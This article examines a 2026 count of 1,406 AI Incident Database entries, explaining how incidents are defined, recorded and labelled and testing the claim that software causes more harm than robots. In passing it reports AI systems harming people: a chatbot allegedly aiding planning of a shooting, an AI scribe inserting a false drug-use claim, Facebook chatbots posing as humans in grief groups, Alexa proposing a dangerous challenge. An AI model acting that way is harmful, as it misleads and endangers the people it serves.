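# The analysis of 1,406 AI incidents and its finding that software, chatbots included, causes more of them than robots

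## What is the AI Incident Database, and what does it count as an incident?

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which artificial intelligence has allegedly done harm. In spring 2026 Paligo, a Swedish company that sells documentation software, sorted all 1,406 entries then in the database. It reported that 49% involved software with no physical machine and 15% involved vehicles or mobile robots. News coverage named chatbots, recommendation systems and automated publishing tools as the leading sources of harm. Whether the figures support that conclusion depends first on what each entry represents.

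### Origins and staff

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, began work on the database in late 2018, modeling it on aviation. Airlines and regulators keep a shared file of accidents and lesser events that might have become accidents. They class a cockpit fire as an "incident" if the crew puts it out quickly and as an "accident" if it burns crew members. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credited this record-keeping with much of the safety of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI developers had no such file. A few people kept lists of failures in Google Docs and on GitHub, but anyone checking for problems with a particular technology had to page through the links. McGregor also borrowed an idea from computer security, where a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures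 gives each known software flaw a number that anyone can cite.

The Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and govern jointly with non-profits, backed the early work. The database went public in November 2020, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. A new non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took over. Its name reflected the founders' hope that companies and governments would pool their own incident records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened as they hoped.

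The AI Incident Database depends on very few people. Its *About* page lists three voting board members and two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor, who is also executive director. Engineers from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, support the software. Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, more than half of the roughly 1,700 recorded by September 2026. The next named contributor, Khoa Lam, has contributed 93.

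### The working definition

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". This version dates from October 2026, some months after Paligo's count. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definition, so it already applied to the entries Paligo sorted. Three of its terms are broader than a reader might expect.

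"Alleged" means that editors record what public sources claim without establishing whether the harm took place. One adequate source, such as a pending lawsuit, is enough. This is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". For example, *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (Atherton, 2026) lists Incident 1487 under a title in which ChatGPT is "Alleged to Have Aided Planning" of a mass shooting at Florida State University. If a court or regulator later finds a violation, the editors can state the finding directly. If the evidence that AI was involved is discredited, they may reclassify or remove the record.

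"Near harm" covers events that caused no harm but easily could have. The AI system must have helped start the chain of events, and something independent of the system must have stopped it. It is near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, or when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. It usually is not near harm when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard is part of the system. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights.

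"Implicated" is probably the widest of the three. Editors consider a system implicated unless the particular harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause, and it may have worked exactly as its developer intended. Incident 1553, for example, concerns a purportedly AI-manipulated video of India's finance minister that promoted an investment scam. The tool the scammers used may have had no defect. Such cases are common. Atherton placed 27 of the 148 IDs added between May and July 2026 under scams, impersonation and fraud, the largest of ten groups. A headline that software "causes" incidents therefore covers many events in which people used software to hurt other people.

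The guide also defines harm broadly, to include injury, financial loss, and psychological, reputational and political harm. The harm need not be severe, so an unjustified account suspension may qualify. An outage does not count merely because thousands of users complained about it, nor does a failed benchmark or a clearly labelled parody. A false answer from a chatbot normally stays out unless someone relies on it or some other concrete harm follows. In legal work, a fabricated citation is a product error if it appears in a private draft, but an incident if it appears in a court filing. One such filing, an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell on 9 April 2026, is now Incident 1558.

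### A stricter test

CSET's researchers wanted a definition that different analysts could apply consistently. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements before they call something an AI harm:

1. an entity (a person, a group, a company, a place or a thing) that suffers the harm;
2. a harm that definitely occurred, or one that had a reasonable probability of occurring;
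3. a direct link between that harm and the behavior of the AI;
4. an AI system.

The third element is not met just because AI was part of the system that did the damage. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The train ran on AI, but the AI had nothing to do with the crash, so Hoffmann and Frase do not count it. They do count the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognized the victim late. CSET is fairly lenient on the second element and accepts a harm that could plausibly have happened.

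CSET annotators applied this test to part of the database (214 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote). Two people classified each incident independently. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show the results by economic sector. In information and communication, 59 of the 82 annotated incidents meet the CSET definition, compared with 6 of 15 in education and 19 of 35 in arts and entertainment.

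A tighter definition removes more than a quarter of the information-and-communication incidents. It also cuts transport and storage incidents from 28 to 21, so the ratio between the two sectors barely changes, from 2.9:1 to 2.8:1. This gives little support to the idea that a stricter definition would erase the gap between software and vehicles. However, the numbers are small, and sectors are only a rough stand-in for kinds of machine. A ride-hailing company's pricing algorithm, for example, could plausibly fall under transport.

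### From news story to incident ID

The entry for Incident 1695, for example, came from a story that the Australian broadcaster ABC published on 14 August 2026. A urologist had used an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and writes it up, and it added a false claim that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms.

Anyone can submit such a story through an online form, giving its URL, title, author, date and full text. The database calls the story a "report", meaning a piece of evidence. An editor then checks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped produce the event, whether there was harm or near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. The scribe case passes fairly easily, because the false statement would probably not have entered the medical record without the software.

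Next the editor searches the existing entries for the same event and adds the story to the matching entry. If there is no match, the editor opens a new incident ID and writes a cautious title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Other fields name who developed the system, who deployed it, and who was harmed or nearly harmed. The front page, AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, shows the ABC story under its new ID with a date of 18 September, five weeks after publication. The delay can be far longer. In October 2022 a local television station covered the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant who tracked an estranged wife with a license-plate reader, and that story, now part of Incident 1690, has a database date of September 2026.

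Later coverage of an incident does not raise the count. If a second outlet covers the scribe story, the patient sues, or a regulator acts, editors should attach the new documents to Incident 1695 as further reports. Incident 3, on the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, already had 18 reports in 2020.

Paligo therefore counted events whose boundaries were set by editors, and these events differ enormously in size. The two Boeing crashes, which killed 346 people, count as one incident. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, while Incident 1566 covers one resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 in a cloned-voice scam. A disinformation campaign can have one ID for the whole operation and another for a single video within it, if the video is well documented on its own.

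Repeated events are harder to handle. Editors use the term "variant" for a new event that involves the same system as a known incident, with much the same cause and harm. Paeth and colleagues point out that popular language models have millions of users, so even a small rate of false answers could affect thousands of people in nearly identical ways. Editors won't write a separate entry for each of those cases, whereas a robotaxi collision happens at a specific place and time and is easy to record as a single incident. This would tend to understate chatbots relative to vehicles, though the entries alone are not enough to measure by how much.

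### Issues and hazards

The AI Incident Database files submissions that describe a danger but no actual event as "issues", meaning harms that have yet to occur or be detected. One example it has published is a headline about small changes to street signs that fool machine learning systems, which is not an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness. Another headline warned that deepfakes threaten online relationships, but it did not qualify as an incident because it described no specific case. Issues do not receive incident IDs, so a count of incidents leaves them out.

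The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs its own monitor, uses "hazard" for events that could lead to harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for actual harm. Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the standard term and planned to adopt it, but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

The definitions also draw slightly different boundaries. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear. The AI Incident Database would count this as a near harm, and therefore an incident. Hoffmann and Frase would call it a near miss, which they class as a kind of harm issue. Under the OECD's wording, it would presumably be a hazard.

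### Size and growth

Outside researchers have copied the database's records at various times. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), a study of what worries people who build on AI models, researchers downloaded every incident then available. More recent figures come from the database's own roundups, such as Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers November 2025 to January 2026.

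| Date | Size of the record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | more than 1,000 reports | McGregor |
| June 2023 | more than 540 incidents | Hoffmann and Frase |
| About August 2024 | more than 750 incidents | Paeth and colleagues |
| 13 January 2025 | 874 incidents | *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* |
| End of January 2026 | up to ID 1361 | Atherton |
| End of July 2026 | up to ID 1618 | Atherton |
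| 19 September 2026 | up to ID 1697 | AI Incident Database |

The highest ID slightly overstates the number of live entries, because editors retire an ID when they find that it duplicates another.

The usual source for yearly totals is the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). It gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. These totals are provisional because, according to a footnote, the numbers for past years keep changing. The chart begins in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so it evidently sorts incidents by when they happened. The Kansas case, entered in 2026, would therefore add one to an earlier year's total.

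The curve also depends on where the editors look. The batch for May to July 2026 contains at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, about a tenth of the total, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backward through the local press. Atherton says such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. Some of the growth since 2022 surely reflects more harm, since many more people now use these systems, but the yearly totals don't show how much of it comes from more coverage or more editing instead.

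Incident counts vary widely with the collection method. The OECD's monitor automatically gathers news stories in several languages. According to Stanford HAI, it logged 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025.

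## What did the analysis of 1,406 incidents find?

The 49% figure comes from *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*, a blog post by Paligo. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Paligo published the post on 30 March 2026 and sent out a press release on 23 April. PPC Land covered it the same day.

Paligo's software is for structured content, which writers store as small labelled pieces and reuse in several documents. The post names one author, Jonathan Björkman, a digital PR specialist. Björkman's work for Paligo includes "earned media" (press coverage that a company doesn't pay for) and search engine optimization. The post ends with five tips for companies that feed their content into AI systems:

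1. Structure the content first, with consistent headings and labels.
2. Keep one authoritative version of each piece.
3. Maintain a clear system of categories and metadata.
4. Check AI output against the source material.
5. Retire outdated material.

This nearly describes the purpose of Paligo's product, and most of it doesn't follow from the data. Supporting it would require a count of the incidents that began with disorganized or outdated documents. Paligo counted sectors, harms, victims, deployers and systems, but published no count of causes. It says contradictory source material is among the most common causes of AI errors, but gives no number. Several of its own examples have nothing to do with documentation, such as fatal Tesla crashes and a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a faulty facial recognition match.

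The fourth tip has better support. Paligo cites a report with fabricated citations that the consultancy Deloitte submitted to the Australian government. Checking the sources would have exposed the fabrications. But Paligo doesn't say how many incidents were like that one.

None of this makes the counts wrong. The incidents are public, and a company with something to sell can still count them correctly.

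### Software and machines

Paligo took its categories from taxonomies (fixed sets of fields and labels) already in the database, and searched the incident records for keywords where labels were missing. The term "software only" matches a field in an early taxonomy by CSET, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. The field records whether the AI was embedded in, or closely tied to, particular hardware. A software-only system has no such tie. Examples include a website's chatbot or a tool for making deepfakes (synthetic or altered media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not).

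Paligo's post rounds its percentages, but PPC Land gives some of them to one decimal place. The counts below are each percentage multiplied by 1,406.

| Kind of system | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only | 49% | 689 |
| Vehicles and mobile robots | 15.1% | 212 |
| Consumer devices | 9.3% | 131 |
| Weapons | 1.9% | 27 |

Software-only incidents outnumber those with vehicles and mobile robots by more than three to one. Paligo also states that there are almost twice as many software-only incidents as incidents with all physical systems combined. The three physical categories in the table add up to 26.3%, which gives a ratio of about 1.9 to 1. PPC Land mentions two more physical categories, CCTV cameras and medical systems, without giving their shares. Those shares must be small if "almost twice" is right.

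That leaves up to a quarter of the incidents, roughly 350, outside the categories in the table. Presumably many had no clear label, or the reports didn't make clear what kind of system was involved. Machines would come out slightly ahead, 51% to 49%, if every one of these incidents involved a machine, but this is very unlikely. In the roughly 100 incidents that CSET labelled under its early taxonomy, 66 were software-only and 16 involved vehicles or mobile robots. So software's lead over vehicles looks real, at least within the database, though 49% is a little short of "most".

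### Sectors, harms, victims and deployers

The post and the press coverage also give the shares of incidents by where they happened, what harm they did, whom they harmed, and who was using the AI. The database's editors define deployers as those "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world" in their guide, which *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes. A deployer may be someone other than the developer.

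| Grouping | Category | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Information and communications | 25% | 352 |
| | Transportation and storage | 13% | 183 |
| | Arts, entertainment and recreation | 11% | 155 |
| | Public administration and defense | 11% | 155 |
| Harm type | Physical safety | 20% | 281 |
| | Financial loss | 16% | 225 |
| | Psychological harm | 14% | 197 |
| | Civil liberties violations | 13% | 183 |
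| Harmed group | General public | 26% | 366 |
| | Democracy and elections | 18.1% | 254 |
| | Social media users | 12.7% | 179 |
| | Named politicians and public figures | 5% | 70 |
| | Students | 4.9% | 69 |
| Deployer | Unknown scammers and fraudsters | 15.1% | 212 |
| | OpenAI | 4.6% | 65 |
| | Google | 4.2% | 59 |
| | Facebook | 3.8% | 53 |
| | Tesla | 3.1% | 44 |
| | Meta | 2.9% | 41 |
| | Microsoft | 2.1% | 30 |
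| | Amazon | 1.9% | 27 |
| | TikTok | 1.8% | 25 |
| Platform | Social media, all platforms | 19% | 267 |
| | ChatGPT | 4.3% | 60 |
| | Facebook | 4% | 56 |
| | TikTok | 1.4% | 20 |

The information and communications sector covers social media, search and advertising. Its incidents include Facebook's "On This Day" feature showing users unrequested reminders of deaths and breakups, and Amazon's algorithm favoring the company's own products. Paligo gives the sector's share of incidents as 25% in its key findings but "one in five" further down, a difference of about 70 incidents. Even if the higher figure is right and all 352 of those incidents were software-only, about half of the software-only incidents would have happened elsewhere, such as in hospitals, courts, schools or shops.

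The ranking of harm types depends on what counts as a type. Paligo lists "democracy and elections" among the harmed groups, at 18.1%. Had it been listed as a type of harm, it would have ranked second, just behind physical safety. CSET's early taxonomy counted harm to social or political systems as a type, and it ranked first, with 19 incidents to 17 for physical health and safety.

The harmed groups are also hard to interpret, because the post doesn't define them. Richards and colleagues, who studied 962 incidents from the same database, reviewed each incident's description and published their categories with explanations. They put a person who is scammed under "public", a person harmed by social media content under "participant", and a well-known person impersonated by a deepfake under "prominent". One of Paligo's examples is a 2024 scam that used deepfake videos of the Australian billionaire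 Andrew Forrest to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform on social media. It could arguably go under all three. Paligo's list has separate entries for the general public, social media users, public figures and "investors and financial victims", and a reader can't tell which would include this scam.

Paligo reports that race was the most common factor where an incident hurt one group more than others, and that it appeared in 16% of all incidents, or about 225. Yet in PPC Land's list of harmed groups, Black people and minority groups rank below women, children and workers, who are each listed at between 3.3% and 3.6%. The two sets of figures probably come from different data fields. CSET's taxonomy has a field for the basis of uneven harm, where an annotator could enter "race" even if the record named the harmed party as "patients" or "job applicants".

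Unidentified scammers are by far the largest group of deployers. Paligo says that the cases without a named deployer mostly involve cloned voices and investment fraud. Their share is 15.1%, coincidentally the same as that of vehicles and mobile robots. A year earlier, Richards and colleagues similarly found that incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes.

OpenAI ranks first among named companies only because the list counts Facebook and Meta separately, though they are the same company under its old and new names. Together they could account for 6.7% of incidents, or about 94, if no incident carries both names. Paligo attributes the ranking to how widely each company's systems are used. That is plausible, but it is an assumption because the analysis doesn't measure use.

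### Paligo's caveats

Paligo cautions that each percentage is the share of incidents in which it identified a category, not the share of total harm. It also notes that one incident may belong to several categories, and that a company's appearance in the records does not mean it was found legally responsible.

The first caveat matters most for the headline result, because an incident can be anything from a fatal crash to Apple's Face ID confusing identical twins. In the early CSET labels on the AI Incident Database, annotators rated 46 of about 100 incidents "negligible", meaning a minor inconvenience or expense that was easy to remedy, and only 6 "severe". People died in 8 of the incidents. Paligo published no severity figures, so software's share of the harm could be well below or well above 49%.

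Adding the shares together could count some incidents more than once, because the categories overlap. The same scam, for example, may cause both financial loss and psychological harm. The percentages may also have different bases. Paligo gives ChatGPT's 4.3% as a share of all incidents but describes the 19% for social media as a share of incidents "where a system was implicated". If that is a smaller set, fewer than 267 incidents (19% of 1,406) involved social media.

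Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics, so they mostly compared similar incidents and looked at who responded to them. Paligo doesn't mention the database's uneven coverage.

### From "software-only" to chatbots

Paligo's claim changed as other outlets repeated it. The post itself contrasts software with physical systems. Its only example of a software incident under that heading is the Deloitte report.

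PPC Land opened its article by naming software as the most common source of harm, and listed "chatbots, recommendation engines, automated publishing tools, and deepfake platforms". These are fair examples, since all four can be software-only. But PPC Land later called them the "four primary software-only system types cited", and Paligo's post contains no such list. PPC Land may have taken the list from the press release, but it still wouldn't show how common each type is.

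PPC Land then promoted the article on the social network Mastodon under the title "Most AI harm comes from software, not robots", adding that chatbots, recommendation engines and deepfakes "dominate the incident record". The news aggregator PulseAugur used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to summarize that post, and listed it as the only source. The summary, *AI harm stems from software, not robots, study finds*, calls the same three technologies the "most frequent culprits". They had originally been listed as examples, without a ranking, and the original figure was a share of incidents rather than of harm. PPC Land's article repeats Paligo's caveats near the end, but the Mastodon post and the summary omit them.

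Paligo's post gives no share for chatbots as a class, for recommendation systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees) or for automated posting tools (software that publishes with little or no human review). The nearest figures are these:

- **Chatbots.** ChatGPT's 4.3% is a minimum. The total would also include other companies' chatbots, such as the one that gave an Air Canada passenger wrong information about fares.
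- **Recommendation systems.** The 19% for social media is a poor substitute. It covers some harm from recommendations, as alleged in a French lawsuit against TikTok, but also Facebook's AI chatbots, which entered online grief support groups uninvited and replied as though they were human.
- **Automated posting tools.** There is no figure at all. The Deloitte report doesn't really belong here, because a consultancy submitted it to a client.

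CSET's early set of about 100 incidents also suggests that "software" shouldn't be read as "chatbots". Software-only systems already dominated that set, although OpenAI wasn't among its five most frequent developers. Annotators tagged 9 of the incidents "recommendation engine", the same number as "autonomous driving". The tags were open-ended, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that incidents can be counted by type of software. Neither Paligo nor PPC Land published such a count for the 1,406 incidents.

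PPC Land also concluded that the AI harm businesses are most likely to face is a chatbot inventing a refund policy or a recommendation system spreading harmful content, rather than a self-driving car crash. This is obviously true for a company that runs a chatbot and owns no self-driving cars, whatever the database contains. The analysis can't support it as a general claim about risk because it has no measure of exposure, such as conversations held or miles driven.

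### Why is physical safety the most common harm?

Physical safety was the largest category of harm, at 20%, even though software was the most common type of system involved. PPC Land's explanation is that software failures often put people in physical danger through wrong medical guidance, dangerous product recommendations or misinformation that leads them to act unsafely.

This certainly happens, but the totals alone don't show whether it explains the 20%. There are about 281 physical safety incidents and about 370 incidents with vehicles, consumer devices or weapons, so machines could account for all of the physical safety incidents, but so could the 689 software-only incidents. Testing the explanation would take a table that counts each type of harm separately for each kind of system, and neither Paligo's post nor PPC Land's article includes one.

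The other available evidence mostly links physical harm to machines. Paligo itself calls vehicles and mobile robots the category most associated with injury and death. According to CSET's notes for annotators on the AI Incident Database, incidents with physical objects are more likely to involve damage or injury, although AI can also do harm without them.

Older figures allow a rough estimate. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, Wei and Zhou (2022) coded 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, most of them from the same database, and found 32 cases of risk to physical safety. Fourteen came from self-driving vehicles and 8 from "intelligent service robots", a group that includes both factory robots and chatbots. Together, the two groups make up about two thirds of the 32 cases.

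Of Wei and Zhou's 17 self-driving incidents, 14 (82%) raised a physical safety problem. If the same proportion held for Paligo's 212 incidents with vehicles and mobile robots, they would account for about 175 of the 281 physical safety incidents (62%). That would leave a little over 100 for consumer devices, weapons, factory machines and software-only systems combined.

This estimate could easily be off. Wei and Zhou's incidents all predate ChatGPT, and the database has since added cases in which people allegedly used a chatbot to plan violence, such as the Florida State University shooting. Software's role in physical harm has probably grown. Still, ordinary crashes most likely explain more of the 20% than PPC Land's account does.

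The line between software and machines is also blurry in one of Paligo's examples, in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested a dangerous electrical challenge to a ten-year-old girl. This is the kind of case PPC Land describes, where bad output from software puts someone in physical danger. But Paligo lists it under consumer devices, presumably because Alexa runs on a speaker in the home. Tesla's Autopilot is also software, and its crashes count as vehicle incidents. The categories record what hardware the AI was attached to, so a software fault can cause an incident in any of them.

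## How were the incidents sorted, and how reliable are the shares?

For most of the 1,406 incidents, nobody had recorded what kind of hardware the AI was part of. Paligo filled the gaps with keyword searches, but published neither the keywords nor the number of incidents it sorted this way. The number matters because searching for a word like "car" leads to different mistakes than having two trained people read the whole story. Outsiders can estimate the number because the database shows how many incidents have each set of labels.

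### How many incidents had labels?

CSET made the early taxonomy that Paligo's categories match. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) announced it on 8 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. On the AI Incident Database's page for this taxonomy, the counts in several fields add up to exactly 100 incidents. The taxonomy and Paligo's list both include the sector "Public administration and defence". CSET's later taxonomy splits that sector in two, so Paligo evidently used the early one.

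Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied the later taxonomy to "nearly 300" incidents, and it has since stopped annotating. Paeth and colleagues counted only 214, perhaps because some labels never reached the published set. This taxonomy also covers hardware. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists questions on whether the AI is embedded in a physical system and what type of system it is.

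The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is meant for working out why a system failed. An annotator records the system's goal, the technology behind it and the technical cause of the failure. News stories seldom describe the engineering, so the annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential" and attaches a snippet of the report as evidence. GMF has no field for hardware, though some goals imply it. The most common goal marked "known" on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, all of which involve vehicles. The hardware is less clear in the 24 face recognition incidents, where the system could be a phone, a street camera or a police database.

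The largest set of labels comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who assign them with a language model. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows 988 incidents, sorted by type of risk, cause, intent and timing.

| Taxonomy | Incidents covered | Share of 1,406 | Hardware field | Sector field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early CSET | 100 | 7% | Yes | Yes |
| Later CSET | 214 to nearly 300 | 15% to 21% | Yes | Yes |
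| GMF | 188 | 13% | No | No |
| MIT | 988 | 70% | No | No |

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that none of the database's taxonomies covers all of it. (MIT's own website does classify the full database, but the extra labels wouldn't have helped Paligo with hardware or sectors.)

If Paligo used only the early CSET labels, the hardware type of 1,306 incidents (93%) had to come from keywords. If Paligo also used the later labels, and no incident was in both sets, at most about 400 incidents had labels, which leaves at least about 1,006 (72%) sorted by keyword. If Paligo also translated GMF's goals into hardware types, again with no overlap, the keyword share would still be 58%. Some overlap between the sets is very likely, and it would raise the last two percentages.

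The unlabelled incidents are also the newest. CSET stopped labelling in June 2024, and the database held a little over 750 incidents that August, so roughly 650 of Paligo's 1,406 were added too late for a CSET label. Chatbots and deepfake tools were by then much more widely used than in 2021, so Paligo relied on keywords most heavily for the kinds of system that the headlines were about.

Some of Paligo's other shares are more reliable. The database's editors name the deployer of the system in each incident, so counting OpenAI's incidents shouldn't require a taxonomy or much keyword searching.

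The figure for race is much less reliable. The published CSET labels list race as a basis of uneven harm in 23 incidents from the early set and 43 from the later one, for a total of at most 66. Paligo's 16% comes to about 225 incidents, so at least 159 presumably came from keywords. Keyword matches for "race" can be wrong because the word also appears in stories about a mayoral race or an AI arms race.

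### How do Paligo's shares compare with CSET's labels?

As a rough check, the table below compares Paligo's shares with the early CSET labels. It also shows the AI Incident Database's sector counts for the later CSET taxonomy, as percentages of 214 incidents.

| Category | Early CSET (of 100) | Later CSET (of 214) | Share of the 1,406 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 26 | 38% | 25% |
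| Transportation and storage | 13 | 13% | 13% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 13 | 16% | 11% |
| Public administration and defense | 12 | 7% | 11% |
| Software-only | 66 | – | 49% |
| Vehicles and mobile robots | 16 | – | 15.1% |
| Consumer devices | 7 | – | 9.3% |

All four of Paligo's sector shares are within two percentage points of the early labels. The later labels are further off, especially for information and communication. (Their 7% for public administration would be up to 14% with law enforcement, which the later taxonomy lists separately.)

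The incidents have changed a great deal since 2021. CSET's annotators judged only 4 of the early 100 to be deliberate or expected, while MIT's labels mark 416 of 988 as intentional. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap. It would be odd if the mix of sectors had barely changed over the same period, so the close match may not mean that Paligo's keywords worked well.

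The close match might instead mean that the sector shares depend heavily on the early labels, for example if Paligo calculated them only over incidents that had a sector label. It might also be luck. If a sector's true share were 25%, a random sample of 100 incidents would usually contain between 17 and 33 from that sector, so a match this close across four sectors takes some luck even when both counts are sound. We can't tell without the keyword list or the number of labelled cases.

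The hardware figures, at least, can't come from the early labels, because 66% and 49% are too far apart. PPC Land's *Most AI harm comes from software, not robots, 1,400 incidents show* (2026) also gives the share for vehicles and mobile robots as 15.1%, and no whole number of incidents out of 100 or 214 rounds to that.

### The incidents with no type

The four system types with published shares cover 75.3% of the incidents, which leaves 347. Only a few of these could involve other machines, such as CCTV cameras, because Paligo says software caused "almost twice" as many incidents as physical systems. If that means at least 1.8 times as many, physical systems make up no more than 27.2% of the incidents, and at least 335 incidents have no type at all. That number would be higher if Paligo counted some incidents under two types.

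CSET's annotators left far fewer blanks. They marked 2 of the 100 early incidents as unknown or unclear. The five most common answers cover 92 incidents, so at most 8 more had no answer, and fewer if some of the 8 involved a rarer kind of hardware.

The blanks probably explain most of the difference between 66% and 49%. Of the incidents that Paligo gave a type, 65% were software-only. The comparable figure for the early CSET labels is between 67% and 73%, depending on what the other 8 were.

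Keywords are also likely to miss software more often than machines. A crash report nearly always mentions a car, but reports of software incidents rarely state that no hardware was involved. The keyword list therefore has to cover every kind of software in advance, and an incident involving a kind it leaves out stays blank. Paligo could have avoided this by counting every incident without a hardware word as software, but it apparently didn't, because that would have left almost no blanks.

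If all the blanks were software-only, the true share would be about 73%. So 49% is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, as long as the incidents Paligo put under software belong there.

### Labelling by two people

Two CSET annotators read the reports on each incident and first answer eight questions about its setting, such as whether it involved physical objects or was a test under controlled conditions. They then judge whether harm occurred, whether an AI system was involved, whether its behavior clearly led to the harm, and whether there is an identifiable victim. They also record the sector, the hardware and how independently the system operated. Colleagues review their answers, and CSET checks a random selection before publication.

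The instructions cover some hard cases. A robot vacuum counts as AI in a physical system, and so does a camera that records only when its software detects a dog. A service that people reach through a browser or an app doesn't count, because the phone or computer is only a means of access. A search for the word "phone" wouldn't distinguish ChatGPT on a phone, which is software by this rule, from Apple's Face ID, which is presumably part of a device because it works through the phone's own camera.

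Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between CSET's annotators without removing them, partly because each person brings different cultural and personal experience. Researchers usually measure such differences with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator labels 66% of incidents software-only, they would agree on 55% of incidents by chance (0.66² + 0.34²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is about 0.78.

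Published scores for similar work are close to that. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organizations respond to AI incidents, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.76 overall but only 0.17 for one category, conflict-of-interest protections. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, reached 0.74 on 2,285 incidents. Its experts corrected labels that a language model had drafted, and a third expert settled disagreements. Starting from the same draft may have raised the experts' agreement. Hardware is probably easier to label than most of these categories, since a reader can usually tell whether a story involves a car.

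However, careful labels don't help much if the sample is unrepresentative. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, CSET acknowledges that the 200 or so incidents it annotated were neither randomly chosen nor representative of the database.

### Labelling by keyword

A keyword search takes much less work. Someone lists words for each category, and a program assigns the category to any incident whose title, description or reports contain one of them. The usual check is to read a random sample by hand and measure how many of the matches are right and how many of the true cases the search found. Paligo reports no such check.

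A made-up keyword rule shows how sorting by title can go wrong. Under this rule, an incident goes under vehicles and mobile robots if its title contains "car", "cars", "vehicle", "robot" or "self-driving", and under software-only if it contains "chatbot", "algorithm", "deepfake" or "app". Paligo's rules may well have been better. Four of the titles below come from the reference list of Paeth and colleagues, and the one about Amazon comes from the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page.

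| Incident | Title | Rule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| 37 | Amazon's Experimental Hiring Tool Allegedly Displayed Gender Bias in Candidate Rankings | None | Software-only |
| 101 | Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm | Software-only | Software-only |
| 145 | Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light | None | Vehicle |
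| 348 | YouTube Recommendation Reportedly Pushed Election Fraud Content to Skeptics Disproportionately | None | Software-only |

The rule classifies two of the five titles correctly and assigns no type to the other three. Because the titles were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do show how an incident ends up with no type.

Adding keywords would fill the blanks but create other errors. "Tesla" would catch the moon incident, but also a scam in which a deepfake of Elon Musk promotes Tesla shares. "Tool" would catch Amazon's hiring software, but also any accident that involves a power tool. Searching the full reports would find more keywords of every kind, including ones the journalist mentions only in passing. The Dutch case is widely known as the childcare benefits scandal, so a program that looks for the letters "car" anywhere in the text would find them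 in "childcare" and label the case a vehicle incident.

Types of harm are harder to sort. If the word "fraud" indicates financial loss, the rule puts the YouTube incident in that category, although it concerned videos about a supposedly stolen election. The rule also puts the Dutch incident there, correctly, because the accusations left families in severe financial difficulty. But a count of scams based on the same word would wrongly include the Dutch incident, which involved false accusations of fraud rather than a scam.

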